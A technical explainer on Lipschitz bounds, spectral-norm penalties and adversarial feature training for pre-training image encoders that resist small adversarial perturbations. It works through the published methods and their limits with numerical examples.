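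In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) extended the result to every ℓp norm. They also discuss why approximating the Lipschitz constant even roughly is NP-hard for three-layer networks. Given an instance of an NP-hard problem, one can build a two-layer network that outputs a positive value somewhere exactly when the instance has a solution, then pass its output through one more ReLU. If there is no solution, the new network outputs zero everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is zero. Otherwise the constant is positive. Even an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a million would be enough to distinguish these cases and so determine whether a solution exists.

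Searching only near one image is also hard, because approximating a ReLU network's highest output over a bounded region is NP-hard. These theorems are about the worst case, so the problem may be easier for a particular trained encoder, but a provider can't count on that.

### The product bound, step by step

Szegedy and colleagues derived the product bound in their paper on adversarial examples. Suppose layer k multiplies its input by a matrix Wₖ, adds an offset bₖ and applies ReLU. Let h and h′ be the layer's inputs for the clean and perturbed images.

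1. The offset cancels, because (Wₖh′ + bₖ) − (Wₖh + bₖ) = Wₖ(h′ − h).
2. The spectral norm ‖Wₖ‖ is the largest factor by which Wₖ can stretch any vector, so ‖Wₖ(h′ − h)‖₂ ≤ ‖Wₖ‖·‖h′ − h‖₂.
3. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. It keeps the gap between two positive numbers, closes the gap between two negative ones and narrows the gap between numbers of opposite sign. Since this holds for every coordinate, it holds for the Euclidean distance.

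Each layer therefore stretches the difference by at most ‖Wₖ‖. The difference starts as δ, and applying the argument to each of the n layers in turn gives

‖f(x+δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖Wₙ‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖δ‖₂.

Qu and colleagues use this bound in the form ∏‖Tⱼ‖·‖δ‖₂, where the encoder is a composition of linear transformations T₁ to Tₙ. They leave out the activations, so their encoder, taken literally, would be a single linear map, because a chain of linear maps is itself linear. The bound applies to real encoders only if activations do not stretch distances, as step 3 assumes. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) states this condition explicitly for the same bound.

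ReLU and tanh meet the condition. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) calculates constants of 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax. Earlier papers had listed 1 for both, which gave valid but looser bounds. GELU, which is common in transformers, does not meet the condition because its slope reaches about 1.13. An encoder with twelve GELU layers needs an extra factor of 1.13¹² ≈ 4.3 in its bound.

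The product depends only on the weights, but for ordinary networks it is very large. Szegedy and colleagues computed the norms for AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Its five convolutional layers had norms of at most 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and its three dense layers had norms of at most 3.12, 4 and 4. Without the last layer, which an encoder would drop, these multiply to about 198,000. If a head's prediction stayed the same for feature movements of up to 0.8, the certified radius would be 0.000004. Changing one colour value by a single brightness level is a perturbation of size 0.004, about a thousand times larger.

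Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising the layers' bounds in training, which is the idea that Qu and colleagues later applied to encoders.

### The factor for each kind of layer

For a dense layer, the factor is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. Software usually estimates it by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) point out in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* that stopping the iteration early therefore gives an estimate that is too small, so a product of such estimates isn't a guaranteed upper bound.

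A convolution slides a small set of weights, the kernel, across the image. This is also a linear operation, so a matrix can represent it. For a layer that maps 64 channels of 32 by 32 values to another 64 channels, that matrix has 65,536 by 65,536 entries, although a 3 by 3 kernel contains only 36,864 weights. Szegedy and colleagues avoided building the matrix by using the Fourier transform. A convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately, so the large matrix splits into one small matrix per frequency, here 1,024 matrices of 64 by 64. If the convolution wraps around at the image's edges, the norm is the largest singular value among these matrices. Gouk and colleagues instead run power iteration with the convolution and its transpose, which accounts for the layer's padding and stride.

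Rearranging a kernel's weights into a small matrix and taking the norm of that matrix can greatly underestimate the norm of the convolution. Gouk and colleagues found that two earlier methods did this, and that the result differed greatly from the true norm for every random kernel they tried. For example, a one-channel 3 by 3 kernel filled with ones has a norm of 3 when rearranged as a row of nine ones. But the convolution adds up nine neighbouring values, so it multiplies a uniform image by 9 everywhere except at the edges. The matrix norm is a third of the right answer, and across ten such layers the bound would be too small by a factor of about 59,000.

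At test time, batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean from each channel, divides by a stored standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned number γ and adds an offset. It can therefore enlarge a change in its input by at most a factor of the largest |γ|/s among the channels, where s includes a tiny constant that software adds to the variance to avoid division by zero. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images, so one image's output depends on the others and this bound doesn't apply.

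Treating batch normalisation as a separate layer can also make the bound much looser. Suppose a convolution outputs one channel at scale 1 and another at scale 0.1, and batch normalisation then multiplies the second channel by 10. The separate norms are 1 and 10, which gives a bound of 10, but merging the two operations into one linear layer gives a norm of 1.

Average pooling over separate 2 by 2 blocks has a factor of 1/2. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window, has a factor of 1 if the windows don't overlap. The factor can exceed 1 if they do, although Szegedy and colleagues give 1 for max pooling in general. With 3 by 3 windows placed every two pixels, as in AlexNet, one value can be the largest in four windows. Raising it by 1 then raises four outputs by 1 each, a Euclidean change of 2.

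Each residual block in the widely used ResNet encoders outputs x + g(x), where x is the block's input and g is a short chain of layers called the branch. By the triangle inequality, the change in a sum is at most the sum of the changes, so Gouk and colleagues bound the block's Lipschitz constant by 1 plus the branch's. Ten blocks whose branches each have a constant of 0.5 give a bound of 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. The bound for a block is never below 1, even when g(x) = −0.5x and the block halves every distance.

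The formula of Qu and colleagues multiplies the layers' norms, so it covers only layers that follow one another in a chain. In a residual network, this product can fall below the true Lipschitz constant if it ignores the shortcuts. For example, a branch with a norm of 0.1 would contribute a factor of 0.1, but the whole block, including its shortcut, may stretch a change by a factor of 1.1. Attention layers need separate treatment because standard ones have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

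### How loose the product becomes

The product assumes that every layer applies its worst stretch to the same perturbation. Consider two layers that each act on two coordinates. The first layer multiplies them by 1 and 0.1, the second by 0.1 and 1:

diag(0.1, 1) · diag(1, 0.1) = diag(0.1, 0.1).

Each matrix has a spectral norm of 1, so the product bound is 1. But each layer shrinks the coordinate that the other preserves, so the combined map shrinks every vector to a tenth of its length, and the true Lipschitz constant is 0.1. Putting a ReLU between the layers doesn't change either number.

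Such gaps multiply with depth. Five copies of this pair in a row still have a product bound of 1, but the true constant is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. The bound is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most. Activations can turn the vector a little, but Scaman and Virmaux argue that in practice the directions tend not to line up. They analysed an idealised case in which each layer has one dominant direction, chosen at random. Even with the most favourable on/off pattern, only a fraction 1/π of the stretch carries over at each activation layer. Five linear layers have four activation layers between them, so the product would be about π⁴ ≈ 97 times too large.

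They also measured the gap in trained networks. They fitted networks with 20 neurons per layer to a function of only two inputs, which let them search a fine grid of inputs for the largest Jacobian norm.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip bound | Grid search | Product ÷ grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 | 45 |
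| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The measured constant rose less than threefold from four layers to ten, while the product rose almost 600-fold. Grid search can miss the maximum, so the ratios may be somewhat too high, though with two inputs the error should be small. The networks were trained without a penalty on their norms. Adding one can reduce the product, and some designs fix every layer's constant at 1.

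SeqLip, in the third column, is Scaman and Virmaux's improvement on the product. It takes neighbouring layers in pairs and finds the on/off pattern of the neurons between them that allows the most stretch. This lowers the estimate when the directions the two layers stretch most don't line up. For layers of about 20 neurons, a computer can try every pattern. For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux use a greedy search, which may miss the worst pattern, so the result is not a strict guarantee. On AlexNet, with different weights from those Szegedy and colleagues used, SeqLip lowered the estimate from 36 million to 5.5 million, which is still too large to be useful for certification.

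*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) compares such estimates with exact values on networks small enough for exact computation. SeqLip's error ranged from about 675% to more than 16,000% across tests. Widening a network raised its exact constant only slightly, while the errors of the fast estimates kept growing.

### Tighter alternatives

The alternatives look at the network near a particular image, or at all the layers together.

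| Method | Valid for every perturbation in a ball? | Tightness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | Yes, around any input | Usually very loose | One norm per layer |
| Jacobian norm at one input | No | Exact until a neuron switches | Low |
| Largest Jacobian norm over the ball | Yes, if exact or bounded from above | Tighter than a global constant | NP-hard to compute exactly |
| Joint semidefinite program | Yes | Often much tighter than the product | Cubic in the number of neurons |
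| Randomised-subspace method | Only after a separate check of the layer norms | No tighter than the product | Low |

The Jacobian norm at an image is easy to compute, but it leaves out neurons that are off at that image, and a perturbation can turn them on. For example, the encoder f(t) = max(0, 10(t − 0.1)) has zero slope at t = 0, but a perturbation of 0.2 moves its feature by 1. Penalising this norm may make an encoder more robust, but the norm cannot be used to certify a prediction because it does not bound the change in features.

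The largest Jacobian norm over the whole ball gives a valid bound. The straight line from x to x+δ stays inside the ball, so the features change along it at a rate no greater than this norm, and their total change is at most ‖δ‖₂ times the norm. In the one-input example, the largest slope within 0.2 of zero is 10, so the bound is 2. This is twice the true maximum, because the slope is 10 for only half of the distance.

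Finding that largest norm again requires a search over on/off patterns, but only those that occur in the ball. Sampling points gives only a lower estimate. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* gives an exact algorithm, but also reports that reasonable upper bounds can take far less computation. To certify a client's image, Qu and colleagues use CROWN to bound the features over the ball directly, without Jacobians. The looseness of the product therefore affects their pre-training objective but not their certificates.

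A semidefinite program (SDP) is an optimisation problem with a constraint that some quadratic expression never becomes negative. ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, build on an SDP called LipSDP, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of all the layers jointly. Suppose a perturbation changes neuron i's input by uᵢ and its output by vᵢ. The slope of ReLU is between 0 and 1, so vᵢ lies between 0 and uᵢ, and vᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) is never negative. LipSDP looks for the smallest L for which some non-negative multipliers λᵢ satisfy

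L²‖δ‖² − ‖change in output‖² ≥ Σ λᵢ vᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ)

for all values of δ and v. In a real network the right-hand side is never negative, so the output can't change by more than L‖δ‖.

On the two-layer example, with ReLU between the layers, the SDP gives the exact answer. With L = 0.1 and multipliers of 0.02 and 2, the left side minus the right side equals 0.01(δ₁ − v₁)² + (0.1δ₂ − v₂)², which can't be negative. The SDP is tighter than the product because it accounts for each coordinate through both layers. Ul Abdeen and colleagues use a separate multiplier for each neuron because other researchers found counterexamples to an earlier version that also linked neurons to one another.

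The computation is hard to scale to large networks because it grows with the cube of the number of neurons. Doubling the neurons takes eight times the work. A single convolutional layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 values has 65,536 neurons.

To scale up, ul Abdeen and colleagues developed a randomised-subspace method. They split the joint SDP into one constraint per layer, τₖI − WₖᵀWₖ ⪰ 0, which requires √τₖ to be at least the layer's spectral norm. They check each constraint only in a small random subspace and add a penalty for violations to the training loss. They report the product of the √τₖ as the bound. Their comparison methods include GloRo, which trains with the product of spectral norms, and LipDiff, which trains with a version of the SDP that is easier to optimise.

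| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Reported bound | Time (s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 77% | 35.5 | 5,520 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipDiff | 80% | 14.8 | 2,777 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Randomised subspace | 83% | 13.6 | 1,102 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet | GloRo | 35.5% | 195,633 | 2,157 | 5.3 |
| ImageNet | LipDiff | 66% | 52,546 | 29,648 | 117 |
| ImageNet | Randomised subspace | 63% | 65,464 | 1,533 | 5.4 |

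The savings in time and memory over LipDiff are large. The bounds are harder to compare because each method was tested on a separately trained network, so a lower bound may reflect a less sensitive network rather than a tighter bounding method. On ImageNet the bounds are also far too large to be useful. Brau and colleagues give a classifier's certified radius as the lead of its top score over the runner-up, divided by √2·L. Even with LipDiff's bound, certifying robustness to a change of one brightness level in one colour value would require a lead of about 290.

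Splitting the SDP also gives up its main advantage. The smallest τₖ that satisfies a layer's constraint is the square of that layer's spectral norm, so the certificate is just the old product bound. The smaller bounds that Ul Abdeen and colleagues obtain must therefore come from training networks with smaller norms. They also present a theorem that the joint SDP gives the same product, but the two-layer example contradicts it, since the joint SDP gives 0.1 there and the product is 1. The theorem also covers only plain chains of layers, while their ImageNet network, ResNet-18, contains residual blocks.

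The random subspace also casts doubt on the bound's validity. Ul Abdeen and colleagues state that the bound holds with high probability, but a small subspace can easily miss the direction that a layer stretches most. Suppose a layer with 1,000 inputs stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and leaves all the others unchanged. A random 10-dimensional subspace typically captures only about 1% of that direction's squared length. The layer then stretches vectors in the subspace by at most about √(1 + 99 × 0.01) ≈ 1.4, so the sketched constraint would use 1.4 where the true norm is 10. Computing each layer's full spectral norm after training would remove this doubt, because the product of those norms is a valid bound for a chain of layers, however the network was trained.

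## How is the bound turned into a pre-training penalty?

Qu and colleagues add the product of the layers' spectral norms to the ordinary pre-training loss. For each mini-batch of m images, training minimises

(1/m) Σ ℓ(i) + λ · ‖T₁‖ · ‖T₂‖ · … · ‖Tₙ‖,

where ℓ(i) is the loss for image i and λ sets the weight of the penalty, 0.00075 by default. The loss ℓ can be MoCo's contrastive loss, or the cross-entropy of a supervised classifier whose output layer the provider later removes. The penalty depends only on the encoder's weights, so it needs no labels and no attacks.

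Qu and colleagues use a small encoder with four convolutional layers of 16, 16, 32 and 32 channels, each followed by ReLU, and a dense layer that outputs 256 features. The encoder has no shortcuts or batch normalisation, so the product of the five layers' norms is a valid bound on how far it can stretch a perturbation. They train it for 500 epochs on 100,000 images in mini-batches of 512, or about 98,000 steps.

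### One training step

With MoCo, each step has four parts:

1. The software computes the contrastive loss and averages it over the mini-batch.
2. It estimates the spectral norm of each of the five layers with ten rounds of power iteration.
3. It multiplies the five estimates together, multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the contrastive loss.
4. It computes the gradient of the total and updates the encoder's weights. It then updates the momentum encoder and the queue as in ordinary MoCo.

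Power iteration finds the direction that a layer stretches most. It starts with any vector v of length one. Each round multiplies v by the layer's matrix W, then by its transpose Wᵀ, and rescales the result to length one. Before rescaling, the part of v along a direction with singular value σᵢ grows by a factor of σᵢ², so v gradually turns toward the direction with the largest singular value. The estimate of the norm is ‖Wv‖. For example, a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged has norm 2. If v starts with equal parts of both coordinates, the estimate is 1.58 at the start, 1.955 after one round and 1.997 after two.

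Once v is known, let u be the unit vector in the direction of Wv. The norm equals uᵀWv, and small rotations of u and v don't change it to first order, so its gradient with respect to W is uvᵀ. A gradient step on the penalty therefore reduces the stretch along v without changing the stretch in perpendicular directions. In the example, this lowers the 2 and leaves the 1 unchanged.

On a rough count, power iteration adds about 1% to the arithmetic. Ten rounds pass one vector through each layer 20 times, while MoCo passes 1,024 image copies forward and runs backpropagation for 512 of them. In *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, Yoshida and Miyato (2017) kept v from one training step to the next and found that one round per step was enough in their experiments. The weights barely change in a single step, so the old v is already close to the right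 direction.

### How hard the penalty pushes

The gradient of the penalty with respect to one layer's norm is λ times the product of the other layers' norms. For five layers with equal norms and λ = 0.00075, this gives:

| Norm of each layer | Product | Penalty | Gradient for each norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 2.34 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| 1.2 | 2.49 | 0.0019 | 0.0016 |

The norms fall by a factor of about four from the first row to the last, while the gradient falls by a factor of 300. With plain gradient descent at Qu and colleagues' learning rate of 0.06, one step reduces a norm of 5 by about 0.03 but a norm of 1.2 by only 0.0001. The penalty therefore quickly makes a very sensitive encoder less sensitive, then has almost no further effect.

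Training stops reducing the product when a further reduction would raise the contrastive loss by more than it lowers the penalty. Suppose that halving the product would raise the contrastive loss by 0.01. Halving a product P lowers the penalty by λP/2, which is more than 0.01 only if P is above about 27. Halving would therefore lower the total loss if the product were 32, but raise it if the product were 20. A larger λ lowers this threshold. Qu and colleagues found that a larger λ also lowers accuracy on clean images, but makes certified accuracy fall more slowly as perturbations grow.

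A value of λ that suits five layers may be far too large for a deeper network. If ten layers each have a norm of 5, the product of the norms is 9.8 million, and the penalty would be about 7,300. For the AlexNet layers that Szegedy and colleagues measured, the penalty would be about 150. An encoder that can't tell the matching key from 4,095 others has a contrastive loss of only ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3. With a penalty of 150, the early gradients would mostly shrink the layers' norms, regardless of the effect on the features.

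### Product or sum?

Yoshida and Miyato derived the same product bound for ReLU networks, but they penalised the layers separately, with (λ/2) Σ ‖Wₗ‖². They wanted better accuracy on new images, and hypothesised that networks sensitive to small changes generalise badly. The benefit was clearest with mini-batches of 4,096 images, where the penalty raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a VGG network (a plain convolutional design) from 85.8% to 88.5%, while weight decay reached 86.3%. With mini-batches of 64, weight decay sometimes did better.

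Weight decay penalises the sum of a layer's squared singular values, so it shrinks the layer in every direction, including those that carry useful information. The spectral-norm penalty acts only on the largest singular value. But for convolutions, Yoshida and Miyato used the norm of the rearranged kernel, a shortcut that can greatly underestimate the true norm.

The sum has much steadier gradients than the product. With a weight of 0.01, the gradient for each norm is 0.05 at a norm of 5, 0.02 at 2 and 0.012 at 1.2, and it doesn't depend on the other layers. The sum also limits the product. If the squared norms of n layers average s, the product of the norms is at most s^(n/2), because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. For five layers whose squared norms add up to 20, the product is at most 4^2.5 = 32.

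However, two networks with the same product of layer norms can have very different sums of squared norms. Layers with norms of 10 and 0.1 have the same product as two layers with norms of 1, but their squared norms add up to about 100 instead of 2. Penalising the sum therefore favours spreading the stretch evenly across layers, whereas a 1% reduction in any layer's norm lowers the product by the same amount.

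Liu, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization*, argue that the weight on a sum has to change with depth. When they trained networks to morph smoothly between shapes, Yoshida and Miyato's penalty with the same weight affected a five-layer and a ten-layer network differently, while a product penalty had more consistent effects. For example, five layers with norms of 5 and ten layers with norms of √5 would both have a product of 3,125, but the sum of squared norms would be 125 for the first network and 50 for the second. The weight on a product is easier to reuse at another depth than the weight on a sum if the total stretch stays about the same, but much harder to reuse if each layer's norm stays about the same.

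Liu, Williams and colleagues also avoid power iteration. They give each layer a learnable limit, scale down any row of the weight matrix whose absolute values add up to more than that limit, and penalise the product of the limits, which bounds the stretch in the ℓ∞ norm. In one test, the method slowed training from 266 to 230 epochs per second. Outside adversarial robustness, *Thermodynamically consistent machine learning model for excess Gibbs energy* (2025) uses a similar product of learned limits in a model of liquid mixtures.

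### From adversarial distance to a penalty on features

Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, brought the sum to pre-training. They start from the adversarial distance Δ, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a correct label. For a linear head without offsets, they prove that

Δ ≥ θ · ‖f(x)‖₂ / max over ‖y−x‖₂ ≤ R of ‖J(y)‖.

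J(y) is the encoder's Jacobian at y, and R is the size of the largest perturbation considered, so the guarantee can't extend beyond R. θ is the cosine of the angle between f(x) and W_c − W_k, where W_c and W_k are the head's rows for the correct class c and the class k that the attacker reaches.

The numerator is the normalised margin that Nern and colleagues use, which is the lead of class c over class k divided by ‖W_c − W_k‖₂. The result is a local version of the composition rule, with the largest Jacobian norm near x in place of the encoder's Lipschitz constant. The proof is that each unit of perturbation shrinks the lead by at most ‖W_c − W_k‖₂ times the largest Jacobian norm, and the label can't change until the lead reaches zero. If the lead is 4, ‖W_c − W_k‖₂ is 5 and the largest Jacobian norm is 10, the adversarial distance is at least 4/(5 × 10) = 0.08.

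Four simplifications lead from this bound to the penalty:

1. *Drop the numerator.* It depends on a head that doesn't exist yet during pre-training.
2. *Use the Jacobian at x alone.* Searching the whole ball around every image would take too long.
3. *Replace the Jacobian's norm with the layers' norms.* If no activation has a slope above 1, the squared norm of the Jacobian is at most the product of the layers' squared norms.
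4. *Replace the product with a sum.* This makes the gradients easier to compute.

The second step would be risky by itself, because a network can be smooth at the training points and change abruptly between them. Liu, Williams and colleagues showed this with a network that morphs a cat into a circle as a parameter t goes from 0 to 1. When they penalised its rate of change at t = 1/3 and t = 2/3, the shape stayed still near those points and nearly all the change took place before t = 1/3. The third step removes this risk, because the product of the layers' norms bounds the Jacobian at every input.

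Yang and colleagues also considered penalising the logarithm of the product, which is a sum of logarithms. They judged that this would take more computation and mainly rescale the gradients, which adjusting the penalty's weight could roughly imitate. The penalty they settled on, which they call rep-spectral, is

(γ/2) · (‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_{L−1}‖²),

where γ is the penalty's weight and L counts all the layers, including the head. The penalty of Yoshida and Miyato also includes ‖W_L‖², the head's squared norm. In pre-training this is wasted effort, because the provider or customer throws that head away.

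The difference shows up clearly in a tiny network. Yang and colleagues trained one with eight hidden neurons on four points at the corners of a square, where opposite corners share a label. Penalising both layers mainly shrank the head and failed to control the hidden layer's norm. Rep-spectral did control it, and the decision boundary moved further from the four points. (The network used GELU activations, whose slope can exceed 1, so the third step doesn't strictly hold for it.)

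### What Yang and colleagues measured

Yang and colleagues estimated adversarial distances with Tangent Attack, a black-box method that uses only the labels a classifier returns. It adds random noise to an image until the label changes, then searches along the line back to the original for a point on the decision boundary. It then checks the labels of nearby points to estimate which way the boundary faces, uses that estimate to find a boundary point closer to the original, and repeats. They ran 40 of these steps per image and used only correctly classified images.

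They switched the penalty on late in training, after the network had learned its task:

| Pre-training | Epochs with penalty | γ | Updates per power iteration | Result with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, one hidden layer | Last 40 of 200 | 0.001 | 1 | With a new head, no loss of accuracy and larger distances |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, supervised | Last 40 of 200 | 0.01 | 24 | Higher accuracy and larger distances |
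| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, self-supervised | Last 100 of 1,000 | 0.01 | 24 | Slightly higher accuracy, small gain in distance |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, then fine-tuning | Last 40 of 120 | 0.001 | 160 | Slightly lower accuracy, larger distances |

The MNIST test is closest to how customers use an encoder. Yang and colleagues discarded the original head, froze the features and trained a new linear head without a spectral penalty. Pre-training with a penalty that excluded the old head gave larger adversarial distances than pre-training with no penalty or with one that included the head. The head is one of only two layers in the MNIST network, so leaving it out of the penalty makes a big difference. The two penalties performed about equally on ResNet-18, which has many layers. Most of the gain on ResNet-18 came from images that had been close to the decision boundary.

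For self-supervised pre-training, Yang and colleagues used Barlow Twins, which trains an encoder to produce matching features for two altered copies of an image while keeping the individual features uncorrelated. The average distance rose only a little, although the most vulnerable images improved more clearly. They acknowledge that the improvement was limited and consider this the more important of their method's two main weaknesses, because their primary goal was better pre-trained features.

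The other weakness appeared in transfer learning. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, all the classifiers reached about 96% accuracy, and those with a penalised encoder scored on average 0.2% lower. The pre-training penalty substantially increased adversarial distances, but adding a penalty during fine-tuning usually reduced them. The best combination was a penalised encoder with ordinary fine-tuning. On three other datasets, of dog breeds, flowers and indoor scenes, the penalised encoder lowered accuracy by at most 2% and increased the average distance by roughly 10%.

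An attack gives only an upper limit on the true adversarial distance, so none of these distances is a certificate. A 10% increase in the attack's distance suggests greater robustness, but a customer can't infer from it how much larger a certified radius would be.

### Smaller features are not safer features

An encoder can lower either penalty by shrinking its features, without becoming any more robust. This is an inference from the formulas, not a result that Qu and colleagues or Yang and colleagues report.

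Take an encoder trained with a contrastive loss based on cosine similarity, like the original MoCo loss. Multiply the weights and offset of its last layer by a number c between 0 and 1. Every feature vector f(x) becomes c·f(x), which has three consequences:

- The contrastive loss stays the same, because cosine similarity depends only on the directions of vectors.
- The last layer's norm becomes c times as large, so the product penalty falls from λP to cλP.
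- Every distance in feature space becomes c times as large, including the distance from f(x) to the nearest decision boundary. A customer can divide the weights in the head's first layer by c and get exactly the same predictions as before.

Scaling down the last layer shrinks the feature-space radius R_F and the stretch bound L by the same factor, so the certified radius R_F/L doesn't change. For example, with five layers of norm 2 and an initial R_F of 0.8, making the last layer 100 times smaller lowers the penalty from 0.024 to 0.00024 but leaves the certified radius at 0.025.

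Because c can be arbitrarily close to zero, scaling the output by c can reduce any encoder's penalty almost to zero without changing its contrastive loss. So for any λ, the lowest total loss that training could approach is the lowest contrastive loss alone. Fixing the norm of the last layer wouldn't prevent this, because in a ReLU network, multiplying the first layer's weights and every layer's biases by c also multiplies the output by c.

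Yang and colleagues say they don't try to control the length of the feature vectors because a later head could compensate for any overall rescaling. Multiplying the features by a constant c doesn't change their lower bound on adversarial distance, because c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. But their penalty keeps only the denominator, so it depends on the scale of the features.

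Supervised pre-training has a similar loophole. The encoder's last layer can shrink by some factor while the temporary output layer grows by the same factor, which leaves the cross-entropy unchanged. Yoshida and Miyato also penalise the output layer's spectral norm, so the increase in its penalty offsets the decrease in the encoder's. Both Qu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues leave the output layer out of the penalty. This focuses the penalty on the layers that customers will use, but it also makes the loophole possible.

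Part of rep-spectral's effect on ResNets may also come from a change in the effective learning rate. ResNets apply batch normalisation after their convolutions, and during training it cancels any rescaling of a convolution's weights. Shrinking a convolution therefore lowers the penalty without changing what the network computes. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) shows that penalising the squared weights of such layers has no regularising effect and instead changes the effective learning rate.

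How much the loophole affects an encoder depends on how training proceeds. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradient of a cosine-based loss is perpendicular to the feature vector and inversely proportional to its length. A perpendicular step always makes a vector longer, so the contrastive loss tends to lengthen features while the penalty shortens them. If a vector of length 1 takes a step of length 0.1, its new length is √1.01 ≈ 1.005. A vector of length 0.1 would take a step ten times as long, which would also bring it to about 1.005. This calculation assumes that each vector moves independently, whereas real training changes weights that all the images share, but it suggests that very short features are unstable. By changing the features' length, the penalty also changes how quickly the encoder learns.

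The spectral-norm gradient doesn't shrink a layer evenly. If the last layer multiplies one coordinate by 2 and another by 1, the penalty first lowers the 2. Once both factors are 1, the bound has halved, but the second feature still varies between images as much as before. This can be a real improvement if the head relies on the second feature. Such uneven shrinkage could explain why a penalty with such a loophole can still increase robustness. Uniform shrinkage alone can't account for larger distances in input space, such as those Yang and colleagues measured, unless it changes how the new head trains.

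A constant encoder is the other degenerate solution. If all the weights are zero, every image gets the same feature vector and the penalty is zero. The contrastive loss prevents this as long as λ is moderate. With 4,095 mismatched keys, a constant encoder has a contrastive loss of 8.3, so an encoder with a penalty of 2.34 has a lower total loss if its contrastive loss is below about 6. If its penalty were 150, the constant encoder would have the lower total.

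This failure would not show up in the average certified radius. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, a classifier on a constant encoder would be right 10% of the time. No perturbation could change its predictions, so each correct image would get the largest radius that Qu and colleagues search, which is 10, and the average would be 1.0. Their own encoder, pre-trained on Tiny-ImageNet, scored 0.138 on CIFAR-10 with bound propagation.

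Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, require robust features to meet two conditions: they must resist adversarial perturbations, and they must vary significantly across the dataset. Before a head exists, a provider can combine the two by dividing feature sensitivity by the typical distance between images:

relative sensitivity = max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of ‖f(x+δ) − f(x)‖₂ / average ‖f(x′) − f(x″)‖₂,

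where x′ and x″ are different images. Rescaling the features changes the numerator and denominator equally. For a constant encoder both are zero, so the ratio is undefined and the failure is obvious. Dividing by the average length of the feature vectors would be less reliable, because a large offset in the last layer makes every vector longer without moving any two of them further apart.

The ratio is a guaranteed upper limit only if its numerator is a proven bound, such as Lε. With L = 32, ε = 0.1 and an average distance of 10, the relative sensitivity is at most 0.32, and this limit stays the same if the features shrink by a factor of 100. The ratio can still miss a problem, because two classes may lie much closer together than two typical images. Once a customer has trained a head, R_F/L or a certified radius computed in input space is the better scale-free measure to report alongside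 accuracy on clean images.

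## What if the worst case is searched for instead of bounded?

The spectral-norm penalty lowers a bound that covers every image and every perturbation, but the bound is often far above the movement any real perturbation causes. A developer can instead run an attack on each training image, measure how far the perturbation it finds moves the features, and train the encoder to reduce that movement. This approach, adversarial feature training, works with any architecture that has gradients, including transformers, whose attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. However, the attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the method doesn't guarantee a limit on how far the features can move.

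### One step of adversarial feature training

Training solves a min-max problem:

min over f of the average over x of [ ℓ(x) + λ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(x+δ) − f(x)‖₂² ].

The inner maximum is the squared feature sensitivity at x. The ordinary loss ℓ rules out the constant encoder. One training step works as follows:

1. *Start near x.* The software picks a small random perturbation δ inside the allowed ball.
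2. *Climb.* It computes the gradient of the squared feature distance with respect to the input and moves δ in the direction that increases the distance. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each pixel value moves up or down by a fixed amount, according to the sign of its gradient.
3. *Project.* If δ has left the ball, the software moves it back to the nearest point inside. Under an ℓ∞ limit, this means clipping each value to the range from −ε to ε.
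4. *Repeat.* It climbs and projects again, often 10 or 20 times.
5. *Update the encoder.* It holds δ fixed and changes the encoder's weights to reduce the total loss.

The toy encoder multiplies one coordinate by 3 and the other by 0.5, and the perturbation δ has an ℓ2 limit of 0.1. The search starts at δ = (0.01, 0.01), which moves the features by 0.03. After two climbing steps of length 0.05 and a projection, δ is about (0.099, 0.011) and moves the features by 0.298, close to the true maximum of 0.3.

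The random start is essential when the attack measures distance from the same encoder's clean features. The gradient of the squared distance is 2J(x+δ)ᵀ(f(x+δ) − f(x)), where J is the encoder's Jacobian. At δ = 0 the difference in features is zero, so the gradient is zero however sensitive the encoder is, and an attack that started at x would never move.

The search tries only some of the allowed perturbations, so it gives a lower bound on the sensitivity, which can be far below the true value. The one-input encoder f(t) = max(0, 10(t − 0.1)) has zero gradient below t = 0.1, so a gradient-based attack that starts there finds no movement, although the true maximum for perturbations up to 0.2 is 1. If random starts are spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, three-quarters of searches fail. With ten restarts, the chance that all of them fail is about 6%.

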